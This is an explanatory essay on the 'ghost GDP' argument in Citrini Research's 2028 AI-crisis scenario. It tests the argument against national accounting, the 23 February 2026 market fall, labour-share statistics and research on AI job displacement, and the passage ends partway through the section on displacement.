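# The "ghost GDP" argument in Citrini Research's 2028 scenario

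## The note, its scenario, and the economics needed to read it

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is an essay about artificial intelligence and the American economy. Citrini Research, an investment-research firm, and Alap Shah, a fund manager, published it on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a fictional memo to investors, dated 30 June 2028, about the previous two years of economic crisis. In this scenario, AI works as well as its makers hoped. It takes over much office work, and output and profits rise, but the people who did that work lose their salaries and spend less. The companies that sold to them shrink, and the losses spread to lenders, insurers and finally the mortgage market.

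The essay ("the note", for short) made the phrase "ghost GDP" famous. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of a country's final output over a period. The memo inside the note, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), uses the phrase for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". For example, a cluster of AI chips can produce what thousands of office workers used to, but it doesn't spend money on dinners or holidays as workers do. Taken literally, the phrase conflicts with national accounting, in which every dollar of recorded output is also a dollar of somebody's income. Two days after the note appeared, Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) applied the phrase to something close to the reverse, namely past inventions that changed daily life but barely registered in the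 statistics.

James van Geelen founded Citrini Research. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as a former Los Angeles paramedic with degrees in biology and psychology, and as the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack. Shah runs LOTUS Technology Management, a fund that bets both for and against shares. Before that, he co-founded the financial search company Sentieo and worked at the investment firms Citadel and Viking Global, according to *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*, a Hidden Forces podcast episode with him. Shah had the idea for the note. The co-authors discussed it, Citrini Research wrote the memo, and Shah wrote two companion pieces. The third part of the series proposes a set of policies called the American Prosperity Compact.

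Neither man is an AI sceptic. Citrini Research had recommended shares in AI infrastructure since its first published piece, and the memo opens with the question of whether that optimism could prove right and still be bad news. The scenario therefore assumes that AI is powerful, and evidence that AI is overrated counts against it.

### The scenario, date by date

Citrini Research calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" near the top, and ends it by reminding readers that it is still February 2026. Because the memo gives precise dates, readers can still check its story against events.

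| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Companies begin to lay off workers whom AI can replace. Profit margins widen and shares rise. |
| October 2026 | The S&P 500 share index comes close to 8,000 and the Nasdaq passes 30,000. Job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15% down on the year. |
| February 2027 | Professionals who still have jobs are saving more, in case they are next. |
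| April 2027 | The rating agency Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software companies' debt. |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The United States is in recession, after two quarters of falling real GDP. |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000, the highest since April 2020. Loans to software companies begin to default. |
| November 2027 | Markets crash, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, holds an emergency meeting. |
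| First quarter of 2028 | Federal tax receipts run 12% below the official baseline. |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 high. House prices in San Francisco are 11% down on the year. |

The boom and the slump overlap less than the phrase "ghost GDP" might suggest. Early in the story, nominal GDP, which is not adjusted for inflation, grows at mid-to-high single-digit annual rates while real wage growth collapses. By the middle of 2027, real GDP is shrinking. Yet a passage set in 2028 says that "the output is still there" and merely no longer passes through households. That seems inconsistent with shrinking real GDP, and it is not clear that Citrini Research noticed.

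In the note, the growth comes before the mass unemployment, and this order answers one objection. The Brainstorm's *AI Debate With Citrini Report Co-Author* (2026), a summary of a podcast debate with Shah, records Brett Winton of the investment firm ARK Invest arguing that 10 percent unemployment, a 30 percent fall in shares and a housing crash are inconsistent with GDP growth of 10 percent. Winton is probably right about that combination, but the note doesn't have them happening at the same time.

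Besides layoffs, the note describes at length how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, find the lowest prices and avoid fees. In the scenario, companies that profit from their customers' habits or impatience lose their margins, including the food-delivery company DoorDash and the card network Mastercard. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, treated these middlemen as the note's main subject and wrote that it had not stressed the replacement of workers. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which discusses layoffs throughout.

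### How likely the authors thought it was

Five days after publication, van Geelen said on Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots that he would "ascribe maybe 10, 15 percent" to the scenario (transcript in StationLM, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, 2026). He described his own base case as closer to his critics' view than to the note. He also thought five to fifteen years was a more realistic span for the disruption than the memo's three or so, which makes it unclear whether the 10 to 15 percent is the chance of this crisis by June 2028 or of a crisis like it at some point.

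Shah's estimate comes from the debate in March. By then, traders on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, put the odds of a "Citrini scenario" at 16 percent. According to The Brainstorm, Shah thought this was too high but believed that even a 10 percent chance would warrant serious preparation.

The Kalshi price had stood at 11.6 percent on 27 February, and Kalshi later reported that it had passed 30 percent, with more than $14 million traded. The contract pays out if at least three of five things happen: unemployment above 10 percent, a fall of more than 30 percent in the S&P 500 from its level when the contract began, a fall of more than 10 percent in house prices, a labour share of gross domestic income below 50 percent, and falling consumer prices. None of these conditions mentions AI, so the price should not be read as the odds that the note's argument is right. A financial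 crisis like that of 2008, with shares, houses and consumer prices all falling, could satisfy the contract without AI replacing any workers. The memo's own ending would apparently miss the condition on shares, because an index 38 percent below 8,000 stands at about 4,960, only some 27 percent below its close on the day after publication.

### The market fall of 23 February 2026

Shares fell that day, a Monday. The S&P 500 lost 1 percent to end at 6,837.75, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 821.91 points, or 1.7 percent, and the Nasdaq composite lost 1.1 percent, according to the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs and investors dump potential* (Choe, 2026). Choe attributed the fall to new tariffs and to fears for companies that AI might undercut, and did not mention Citrini Research.

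Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) raised the possibility that the market dip was the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Axios counted 19 million views in a day for the social-media post that launched the note. Within the week, the trading firm Citadel Securities had issued a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight (Fortune, 2026).

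The best evidence that the note moved prices is that many of the companies whose shares fell are named in it, as the economics writer Noah Smith observed in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. DoorDash dropped by more than 6 percent, according to Digital Today, and American Express and the private-equity firms KKR and Blackstone also fell. Smith found DoorDash's drop especially telling because anyone could have cloned its software before AI, and its profits depend on a network of drivers and customers that a coding tool cannot create. He also doubted that analysts who follow Mastercard had never thought about AI until a blogger mentioned it. He concluded that traders had read the post, got scared and sold the stocks it mentioned.

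But there was other news around the same time. On the Friday the Supreme Court had struck down President Donald Trump's sweeping import tariffs, and on the Saturday Trump raised the planned replacement from 10 to 15 percent. On the Monday Anthropic, an AI company, announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernise software in COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. IBM's shares fell by 13.13 percent, which Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* attributes to that announcement. The Dow weights companies by share price, so IBM's loss of $33.78 a share took about 200 points off the index, roughly a quarter of the day's fall. KKR fell almost 9 percent, but its sector already had problems. Reports had come out the week before that Blue Owl Capital, which lends to software companies, was restricting withdrawals by its investors.

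The timing within the day helps a little in separating the effect of tariffs from that of the note. Before trading opened in New York, S&P 500 futures were down only 0.22 percent, which Edwards (2026) attributed to tariffs in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization that Trump*. In *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, Sosnick (2026), of the broker Interactive Brokers, recounted that the index then opened about flat and even rose for a while, before fears about AI pushed down software shares and then financial ones. Traders had known about the tariffs since Saturday, so tariffs probably explain little of the later slide. But the note had been public since Sunday, so by the same reasoning it probably explains little either, unless many traders read it only on Monday morning. Krugman said only that the note "may have played a role", which seems about right. It seems to have had a real effect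 on the companies it names and an unknown, perhaps small, effect on the index. Van Geelen told Odd Lots that he would have left out individual stocks had he expected 30 million views.

### The displacement spiral

The scenario's dated events are driven by a loop that Citrini Research calls the "human intelligence displacement spiral". AI gets better, companies need fewer people, the people they lay off spend less, and companies with squeezed margins buy more AI. Smith complained that the note has no explicit model of the economy, so readers cannot see why the crash follows. He has a point, because several steps have to be filled in before anyone can test the argument. With those steps supplied, it runs as follows.

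1. AI raises output while the income from that output shifts from wages to profits. GDP looks healthy as many households grow poorer.
2. Companies shed white-collar workers faster than the economy creates new work for people.
3. Workers who have lost their salaries, or fear that they will, cut their spending.
4. Nothing makes up for the lost spending: the owners who receive the profits do not spend enough, investment in AI does not fill the gap, and lower prices do not tempt other customers to buy enough more.
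5. Companies with weaker sales and thinner margins buy more AI and lay off more people, and the loop begins again.
6. Loans and mortgages that depended on those salaries, or on the revenue of software companies, go bad. Lenders pull back, and spending falls further.
7. Central banks and governments act too late, or with tools that do not reach the cause.

Citrini Research describes this as a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". In engineering, negative feedback stabilises a system, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room, but Citrini Research means a loop in which each turn makes the next one worse. It contrasts this loop with an ordinary recession, which corrects itself. For example, builders put up too many houses, construction slows, interest rates fall, and cheap loans bring the builders back. In the scenario, the cause is AI that keeps improving, and a slump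 doesn't reduce its ability to do office work.

Even so, a loop in which each loss causes another can still die out. Suppose a dollar of lost spending leads companies to automate away jobs that supported another 50 cents of spending, the loss of those 50 cents leads to a loss of 25 more, and so on. The total loss approaches two dollars. It grows without limit only if each dollar lost causes the loss of at least another dollar. The claim that the spiral has "no natural brake" therefore depends on how strong these links are, and the note gives no estimate of their strength.

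### The economics in one small example

Most of the links concern who receives income and what they do with it. An imaginary economy with no government or foreign trade is enough to show how these links work. It produces final goods and services worth $100 a year.

One can calculate its GDP in three ways, by adding up the value of the final output, what buyers spend on it, or the wages and profits people earn from producing it. Each total is $100, because someone receives whatever a buyer pays. Goods that a company makes but doesn't sell count as the company's own spending on inventory. In real economies, statisticians measure the income side separately as gross domestic income, which differs from GDP only because of measurement errors.

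If workers receive $60 of the income and owners receive $40, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is 60 percent. In real statistics, its level depends on the measure, such as whether it includes benefits or self-employed earnings. Citrini Research uses labour's share of GDP, which falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent by 2028 in its scenario.

The marginal propensity to consume, or MPC, is the share of an extra dollar of income that its recipient spends on consumption. Suppose it is 0.9 for workers and 0.4 for owners, and for simplicity that these shares apply to all their income. Workers then consume $54 and owners $16, for a total of $70, and together they save $30. For all the output to be sold, someone must spend another $30. In this example, companies do so by investing in buildings, machines and software. Aggregate demand, the total spending on final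 output, is therefore $70 plus $30, just enough to buy everything produced. In a real economy, it would also include government purchases and exports minus imports.

Now suppose AI moves $10 from wages to profits, which lowers the labour share by ten points, as in the note. Workers consume $9 less and owners $4 more, so consumption drops to $65. If companies still invest $30, $5 of output has no buyer. The gap is only half of the lost wages because owners spend some of the extra profits. If workers and owners had equal MPCs, there would be no gap.

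The interest rate determines what happens to the $5. At full output, people now want to save $35, but companies want to invest only $30. A lower rate makes borrowing cheaper, so more projects are worth starting. Suppose each percentage point cut from the rate adds $2 of investment and doesn't change saving. Then a cut of 2.5 points closes the gap. The natural rate of interest is the rate at which desired saving equals desired investment when the economy is at full capacity. If it was 4 percent before the change, it is now 1.5 percent. A central bank that moves its own rate to 1.5 percent keeps output at $100, and the country consumes less and invests more without anyone having to be out of work.

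If the rate stays at 4 percent, companies cut production instead. That lowers incomes, which lowers consumption again, until incomes are so low that people save no more than companies want to invest. With income split evenly between workers and owners, the economy saves 35 cents of each dollar, so saving falls to $30 when income falls to $85.70 (30 divided by 0.35), which means a $5 shortfall has reduced income by more than $14.

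Central banks can usually prevent this by cutting interest rates, but they cannot cut them without limit. Savers can hold cash, which pays zero, so a rate far below zero would drive money out of the banks. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound. Suppose AI moves $20 from wages to profits. The gap at full output is then $10, and closing it would require cutting the rate by five points, to minus 1 percent. The central bank stops at zero, so investment reaches only $38 and output settles at $95.

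| | Before AI | $10 moves to profits, rate stays at 4% | $10 moves to profits, rate falls to 1.5% | $20 moves to profits, rate falls to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Consumption | $70 | $55.70 | $65 | $57 |
| Investment | $30 | $30 | $35 | $38 |
| Output | $100 | $85.70 | $100 | $95 |

Falling prices would make matters worse, because a borrower cares about the interest rate after inflation. When prices drop by 2 percent a year, a loan at zero interest costs 2 percent in real terms. All the MPCs and responses to interest rates here are invented, so the sizes of the effects are not estimates for the United States, but their direction holds more generally. A shift from wages to profits lowers consumption if owners spend less of each dollar than workers do, and it lowers output only if investment or other spending doesn't rise enough to offset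 the drop.

The last term is the velocity of money, which is GDP in current dollars divided by the stock of money. If the example economy holds $25 of money, each dollar pays for final output four times a year, and about 3.4 times in the slump, when GDP is $85.70. Citrini Research writes that velocity "flatlined" as AI took over the work. Taken literally, this means little, because velocity can stay flat while nominal GDP grows briskly, provided the stock of money grows at the same pace. A fall in velocity would not reveal ghost output either, since velocity is calculated from total recorded GDP, regardless of who earned it.

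## What "ghost GDP" can mean in the national accounts

The spiral starts when AI raises output while the income from that output shifts away from workers. Citrini Research calls the result ghost GDP and defines it as output in the national accounts that never circulates. This could mean output that nobody buys, output whose proceeds go to owners rather than workers, or output that makes a country look richer without doing much for most households. Only the second meaning can support the rest of the argument.

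### The accounting objection

Frank Flight's rebuttal for Citadel Securities (2026) relies on GDP being equal to total spending on output. If real GDP rises, consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports must have risen. Flight concluded that measured output cannot rise while aggregate demand collapses.

The economist Brian Albrecht made the same objection from the income side in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), where he wrote that ghost GDP is "not a thing." If a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers, customers pay the cluster's owner for that work. When labour's share of income falls, the income goes to the owners of capital, who consume some of it and save the rest.

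Both are right that output cannot rise without matching spending and income. But the identity holds whether GDP is high or low, so nobody can use it to predict which way GDP will move. Suppose laid-off workers spend $10 billion less and nobody else spends more. Companies then sell $10 billion less, production and incomes fall by the same amount, and output, spending and income still match. *Never Reason from an Accounting Identity, Redux*, also on Albrecht's website, criticizes this kind of inference in Peter Navarro's argument that a smaller trade deficit must raise growth because net exports are part of GDP. Similarly, a person's income equals their saving plus their consumption, but nobody thinks spending more will raise their income.

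So the objection works against a story in which output rises while demand collapses, but not against one in which both fall. Citadel Securities partly allows for this by saying that a contraction would need labour income to fall without investment, government transfers or foreign demand making up for it. Those conditions are reasonable, but they concern how people behave rather than how statisticians add up the accounts. The rebuttal also claims that a lasting slump would take near-total replacement of human labour, which doesn't follow from the accounts. In the $100 economy described earlier, moving $10 from wages to profits was enough to leave $5 of output without a buyer when interest rates didn't change.

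In the national accounts, investment can boom while consumer spending collapses, so Economic Forces also goes too far when Albrecht thinks the note cannot reconcile the two. When the interest rate fell in the $100 economy, investment rose by the $5 that consumption had lost, and GDP did not change. A better question is whether companies would keep investing while their customers bought less, but the accounting identity can't be used to answer it.

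### Output that nobody buys

Taken literally, ghost GDP would be output without a buyer, which the national accounts can record only as investment in inventory. If a carmaker builds 100 cars and sells 95, GDP exceeds sales for a while. When the carmaker runs out of room to store unsold cars, it builds fewer, and GDP falls. Economists have long known about recessions of this kind, and AI has no special role in them.

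AI probably makes unsold output less of an issue, because AI agents mostly produce services, such as customer support, that can't be stored as inventory. Reports that a computing cluster generates but nobody pays for add nothing to GDP. Software that a company makes for its own use is an exception, because it counts as investment.

The American figures for the third quarter of 2026 don't show a pile of unsold goods either. Consumer spending and private fixed investment, which exclude inventories, together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). GDP grew more slowly, at 4.3 percent. Buyers spent part of the difference on imports, which add nothing to American output.

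### A company that replaces staff with AI

An example in the note shows what "ghost GDP" can still mean if all output has a buyer. A company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, which cuts its total costs from $105 million to $90 million. Citrini Research uses the example to argue that weak demand would not slow spending on AI, because each company's AI budget grows even as its total costs fall.

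To work out the effect on GDP, suppose the company's revenue is $120 million both before and after, it has no other costs, and its AI supplier is American and buys nothing from other businesses. Adding up the two companies' sales would count the AI twice, once when the supplier sells it and again in the price of the company's product. Statisticians avoid this by adding up each company's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies.

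| $ million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Client's revenue | 120 | 120 |
| AI that the client buys | 5 | 20 |
| Client's value added | 115 | 100 |
| – wages | 100 | 70 |
| – profit | 15 | 30 |
| AI supplier's value added | 5 | 20 |
| Contribution of both companies to GDP | 120 | 120 |

The workers have lost $30 million, half of which is now income for the AI supplier and half profit for the client. GDP hasn't changed, and all of it is still someone's income, but wages have fallen from 83 percent of the income from this output to 58 percent. The real drop would be somewhat smaller, since the supplier also has engineers to pay.

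Output also doesn't grow in the example, because the company makes what it made before with fewer people. The same goes for the cluster in North Dakota. Replacing workers frees up resources for growth, but by itself it only changes who receives the income. For GDP to grow as quickly as it does early in the scenario, somebody has to buy more than before, perhaps because the company expands or the people it laid off make something else.

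The result depends on three of the assumptions. If the AI supplier were foreign, its share would not count as American output, and American GDP would drop from $115 million to $100 million. If competition forced the client to pass on its $15 million saving, revenue would fall to $105 million. GDP in current dollars would also fall by $15 million, but real GDP would stay the same, because customers would get the same product for less. If enough of the client's customers were people whose own employers had bought AI, the client would sell less and real GDP would fall.

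One of the better criticisms of the note comes from the assumption about prices. In *Good Things Are Good*, the journalist Josh Barro (2026) pointed out that many of the savings in the note reach consumers and ordinary companies. When DoorDash's margins vanish, for example, the money goes to diners, drivers and restaurants. When companies replace expensive software subscriptions with cheap AI, they keep the difference. He considered this incompatible with the gains going to a small group.

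He is right that the note exaggerates how much of the gain AI companies could keep, but labour's share can fall even if they don't keep most of it. In the example, half of the lost wages go to the client's owners, whether the client is an insurer or a biscuit maker. Savings would protect the labour share only if they reached people as higher wages. Lower prices also help households by making their income go further, but they don't change how companies divide income between workers and owners.

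In the national accounts, ghost GDP can only mean real output, with real buyers, whose income goes to owners instead of workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, read the phrase in roughly this way, as output that benefits the owners of computing power. Capital Economics' *On that AI "doom loop"*, a note to clients who had asked about the scenario, describes the danger without relying on the idea of ghost GDP. The benefits of AI might go to a small number of technology companies as excess profits, and if those companies tried to save them, demand and then income would fall. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, attempts to turn the scenario into equations and defines ghost GDP as the growth of output minus the growth of labour income.

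Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of GDP falls. The labour share in the note drops from 56 to 46 percent. If GDP rose by more than about 22 percent over the same years, workers as a group would take home more dollars at the end than at the start. Ghost GDP in this sense can therefore be large while total pay is rising, and it threatens consumer spending much more when GDP grows slowly.

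### Output that does little for households

The phrase can also be a complaint about what GDP measures. GDP includes the building of data centres, which people don't consume. Robert Barro's *Double-Counting of Investment* (2020) makes this complaint precise. A machine counts towards GDP when someone builds it, and the income it later earns for its owner counts as well, although the present value of that income equals the machine's cost. National income therefore overstates both how much a country can sustainably consume and the share of income that goes to capital. Barro's alternative measure, permanent income, treats investment as an expense. In an economy that grows at a steady pace, permanent income equals consumption.

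The complaint is fairly strong for AI because computer chips go out of date within a few years. GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract for equipment wearing out, so a country that replaces its chips every few years records a lot of output just for keeping what it has. Columbia Business School, in an article on AI investment and company accounts, recommends reading GDP alongside three measures that a boom in capital spending cannot raise by itself: real consumption per person, real wage growth and total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used).

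All of this is fair, but it does not explain the unemployment in the note's scenario. A country can invest heavily, get little immediate benefit, and still have full employment, because spending on a data centre pays electricians just as spending in a restaurant pays cooks. This account also fits poorly with the note's own examples. Josh Barro asks readers to imagine two married nurses who keep their jobs in 2028. They pay less for insurance, holidays and the sale of a house, so their real income has risen, and he expects them to spend the difference. With unemployment at 10.2 percent, most households in the scenario still have work. Some of them may be earning less, but many would benefit from AI's output through lower prices.

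### The claim about velocity

Citrini Research supports the phrase "ghost GDP" by writing that the velocity of money "flatlined". A constant velocity is compatible with brisk growth, so "flatlined" may mean that velocity fell to zero. That is impossible, because it would mean that nobody bought any final output.

The most generous interpretation is that velocity fell because owners left their new profits in the bank. But if GDP in current dollars grows by 6 percent in a year while velocity falls by 5 percent, the stock of money must grow by nearly 12 percent. The memo doesn't mention any such expansion. Without one, idle profits would lower GDP, and the boom of 2026 would not happen.

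Chen tries to defend the claim with a proof that velocity falls whenever the labour share does. The paper starts from the usual definition of velocity, but partway through the proof it treats velocity as proportional to the share of output that households consume, plus a term for government transfers. The conclusion then follows easily, because workers consume more of each dollar than owners do. Velocity, however, also counts money spent on investment, such as purchases of chips. In the $100 economy with $25 of money, consumption fell from $70 to $65 and investment made up the difference. GDP was still $100, so velocity was still four, whereas by Chen's formula it would have dropped by 7 percent.

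Chen and Citrini Research both seem to mean that consumption becomes a smaller share of GDP. That share is easy to measure directly, without using the stock of money.

### When ghost GDP could happen

The accounts also limit when the phrase can apply. During the scenario's boom in 2026, output per hour rises faster than at any time since the 1950s, and companies put record profits back into AI. This part is coherent because GDP includes business investment, so it can grow even if consumer spending is weakening.

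Once real GDP shrinks in the scenario in 2027, the national accounts show the drop in output that people experience. In the statistics, this is an ordinary recession, whatever caused it.

Citrini Research's later line that "the output is still there" could be defended in two ways. Real GDP might have fallen from such a high peak that it is still above its level in, say, 2025. Or "output" might mean what the economy could produce, since the chips and models still exist. Citrini probably meant something closer to the second, but idle capacity is not part of GDP. The memo's related statement that productivity is surging in 2028 is consistent with falling output. If output falls by 2 percent while hours worked fall by 6 percent, output per hour rises by more than 4 percent.

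Ghost GDP can therefore describe only the boom before the crisis it is supposed to explain. This makes it a poor warning sign, because the first phase of the scenario would show strong growth and a falling labour share, and so would a boom that no slump followed.

### Output that GDP misses

Axios used "ghost GDP" for inventions that barely showed up in the statistics, a problem that AI may well make worse. GDP values things at the price people pay for them, so something useful that costs almost nothing adds almost nothing to GDP.

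Suppose a tenant who would have paid a lawyer $300 for a letter gets an equally good one from a free chatbot. GDP in current dollars is $300 lower, and the tenant is better off. In principle, statisticians can treat this as a fall in the price of legal letters and leave real GDP unchanged. But they would have to count the two letters as the same product, which they seldom do when building price indexes.

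The note has many cases like this, though Citrini Research doesn't present them that way. In its version of 2027, the commission for a home buyer's agent falls from 2.5–3 percent to less than 1 percent. On a $500,000 house, that removes at least $7,500 from GDP in current dollars, though the buyer gets the same house. The median American's use of AI also rises tenfold within months, but much of it runs on people's own phones and costs next to nothing, so the increase could barely show up in GDP.

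Even the AI that people do pay for can add little to real growth because of how statisticians calculate it. Roughly, they average the growth of all products, weighting each by its share of total spending. If AI services make up 1 percent of spending and double in quantity, they add about one percentage point to growth. If their price then collapses and their share shrinks to 0.1 percent, the next doubling adds only a tenth of a point. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

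AI that businesses buy is even harder to see in GDP. The $20 million that the company in the example spends on AI is an input rather than final spending, so it reaches GDP only through the price of what the company sells. If a hospital uses AI to catch more tumours and charges the same as before, GDP may not change. Software that a company writes for itself counts as investment, but statisticians value it mostly by what it cost to write. A tool that lets one programmer do the work of five can therefore make the same software look like a smaller investment.

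Statisticians can also easily confuse inputs with investments. A company's purchase of $1 million of American equipment adds $1 million to GDP if they record it as investment, but nothing if they record it as a running cost. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, suspected that the Bureau of Economic Analysis had mistaken some business investment for spending on inputs and so left it out of GDP. It based this suspicion on a gap between measured income and measured production, and on oddities in the data that began in early 2022, before the current AI boom.

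### The American economy in 2026

By late 2026, the totals looked somewhat like the first phase of the scenario. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the economy had more momentum than people had thought, since the first estimate had been 3.4 percent. In current dollars, GDP grew at a rate of 6.2 percent, which fits the mid-to-high single digits in the memo.

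Gross domestic income also grew, by 4.4 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. A good deal of it went to owners, with corporate profits rising by $384 billion in the second quarter and by another $206 billion in the third.

So far, productivity growth has fallen short of the scenario. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That is respectable but well short of the strongest growth since the 1950s, since American productivity grew faster around the turn of the century. Stephen Messer's *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026) argues that the AI boom won't show up in productivity until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it. If he is right, the scenario's layoffs and its productivity boom may not coincide as closely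 as the memo assumes.

AI also explains less of the growth than the headlines suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. A $100 chip from Taiwan adds $100 to investment, but statisticians subtract $100 for the import. Adding the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom brought his estimate to about 0.6 percent. He left out any productivity gains from AI, which he thought were visible "if you squint".

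Economists at the Federal Reserve Board came to a similar view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI's effect on productivity appeared small, and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. They did most of their analysis by June, so they could have missed a later change.

### Which labour share?

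The workers' share of income seems to be the figure that fits the scenario best. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Compared with the note's fall from 56 to 46 percent, the third-quarter figure makes it look as though more than six of the ten points have already gone.

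That comparison is wrong because the two figures almost certainly measure different things. The 49.6 percent figure is employees' pay as a share of all income in the economy. It leaves out what self-employed people earn by working, and the total includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which involves no wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes another measure for nonfarm businesses, which adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work and excludes government and owner-occupied housing.

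Citrini Research doesn't name its source, but 56 percent looks like the Bureau's measure. Phillips (2026) showed in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that this series has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Citrini calls its figure a share of GDP, which isn't quite what the Bureau measures, but this is a common shortcut. Crosby (2026) describes the Bureau's figure the same way in *A new low for American workers*.

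| Measure | Earlier level | Latest or final level |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits, share of gross domestic income | At least 50% in every full year from 1929 to 2025 | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Labour share in nonfarm businesses | 63.9% (first quarter of 2000) | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| "Labor's share of GDP" in the note | 56% (2024) | 46% (2028, in the scenario) |

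The Bureau's measure has also fallen a long way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low, down from 53.7 percent the quarter before. If the note's 56 percent comes from this series, about three points of the scenario's ten-point fall had happened by the middle of 2026. Reaching 46 percent by the second quarter of 2028 would take a fall of about 0.85 points every quarter. The latest quarterly fall, of 0.9 points, was about that fast, but quarterly figures vary widely and statisticians revise them. The average quarterly fall since 2000 has been about 0.1 points.

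Income is shifting from workers to owners, as in the first link of the spiral, but that doesn't show that AI is the cause. Most of the decline in workers' share of income since 2000 happened before ChatGPT was released. Phillips attributes the recent part to workers' bargaining position, which has worsened markedly over about five years. Carollo and colleagues found only small and mixed effects of AI on the labour market, so it is hard to attribute much of the decline up to mid-2026 to AI.

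## Whether white-collar jobs disappear faster than new work appears

Lost wages pull down consumer spending only if companies shed office workers faster than those workers find other work. The note tends to treat two claims as one: that AI becomes able to do most white-collar work, and that companies then cut staff faster than new work can absorb them. By late 2026 the first claim looked fairly strong, but the data gave little support for the second. The data are too coarse, though, to rule out that AI has eliminated some jobs.

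### What AI could do by late 2026

Citrini Research's scenario starts in late 2025, when tools that write and run code by themselves suddenly got much better. By June 2028, AI agents in the scenario carry out research projects lasting many weeks and write essentially all code.

In late 2026 AI was well on the way there. Agents could plan work, query databases, run code, coordinate with other agents and complete tasks with many steps. People were also using them far more. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives its customers access to hundreds of models. It counted tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and treated a response as agent work if it ended with a call to a software tool. Agent work rose from 1.8 trillion tokens in September 2025 to 371 trillion a year later, and from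 8.5 to 76.8 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens, and its customers are probably keener on agents than most people, but these limits are unlikely to account for a 200-fold rise in a year.

AI that can do many of the tasks in a job may still be unable to do the whole job. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index covering 146 countries, estimates that people could delegate 35.2 percent of working time to AI agents, but only 2.5 percent fully. These worldwide figures include farmers and builders, so the shares for American office work are presumably much higher.

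*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) puts 30.1 million U.S. workers, or 23 percent, in occupations that score above 0.5 on a zero-to-one scale of exposure to AI. An older method of scoring the same occupations gives 36.2 million, so whether about six million workers count as exposed depends on the method. Both numbers are well below the half of all employment that Citrini Research calls white-collar and treats as at risk from AI. A high score also doesn't mean that AI will replace workers, since it may just as well help them do their jobs.

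Even so, the tasks that AI cannot do are a weak basis for arguing against the note, because there are fewer and fewer of them. That does not necessarily mean companies will need fewer people.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Economists usually study this question using a framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat the economy as a list of tasks. Displacement happens when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Reinstatement happens when new tasks appear in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning that they compare better with machines at those tasks than at others. Automation also makes goods cheaper, which leaves customers with more money to spend on what people still produce.

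Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks, of which people do 60 and machines do 40. AI takes over ten of the human tasks, leaving 50. If ten new tasks appear that only people can do, people have as much work as before, but they now do 60 tasks out of 110, so their share of income falls from 60 to 55 percent. Restoring the share to 60 percent would take 25 new human tasks. So a falling labour share, like the one in the American data, doesn't show that jobs are disappearing.

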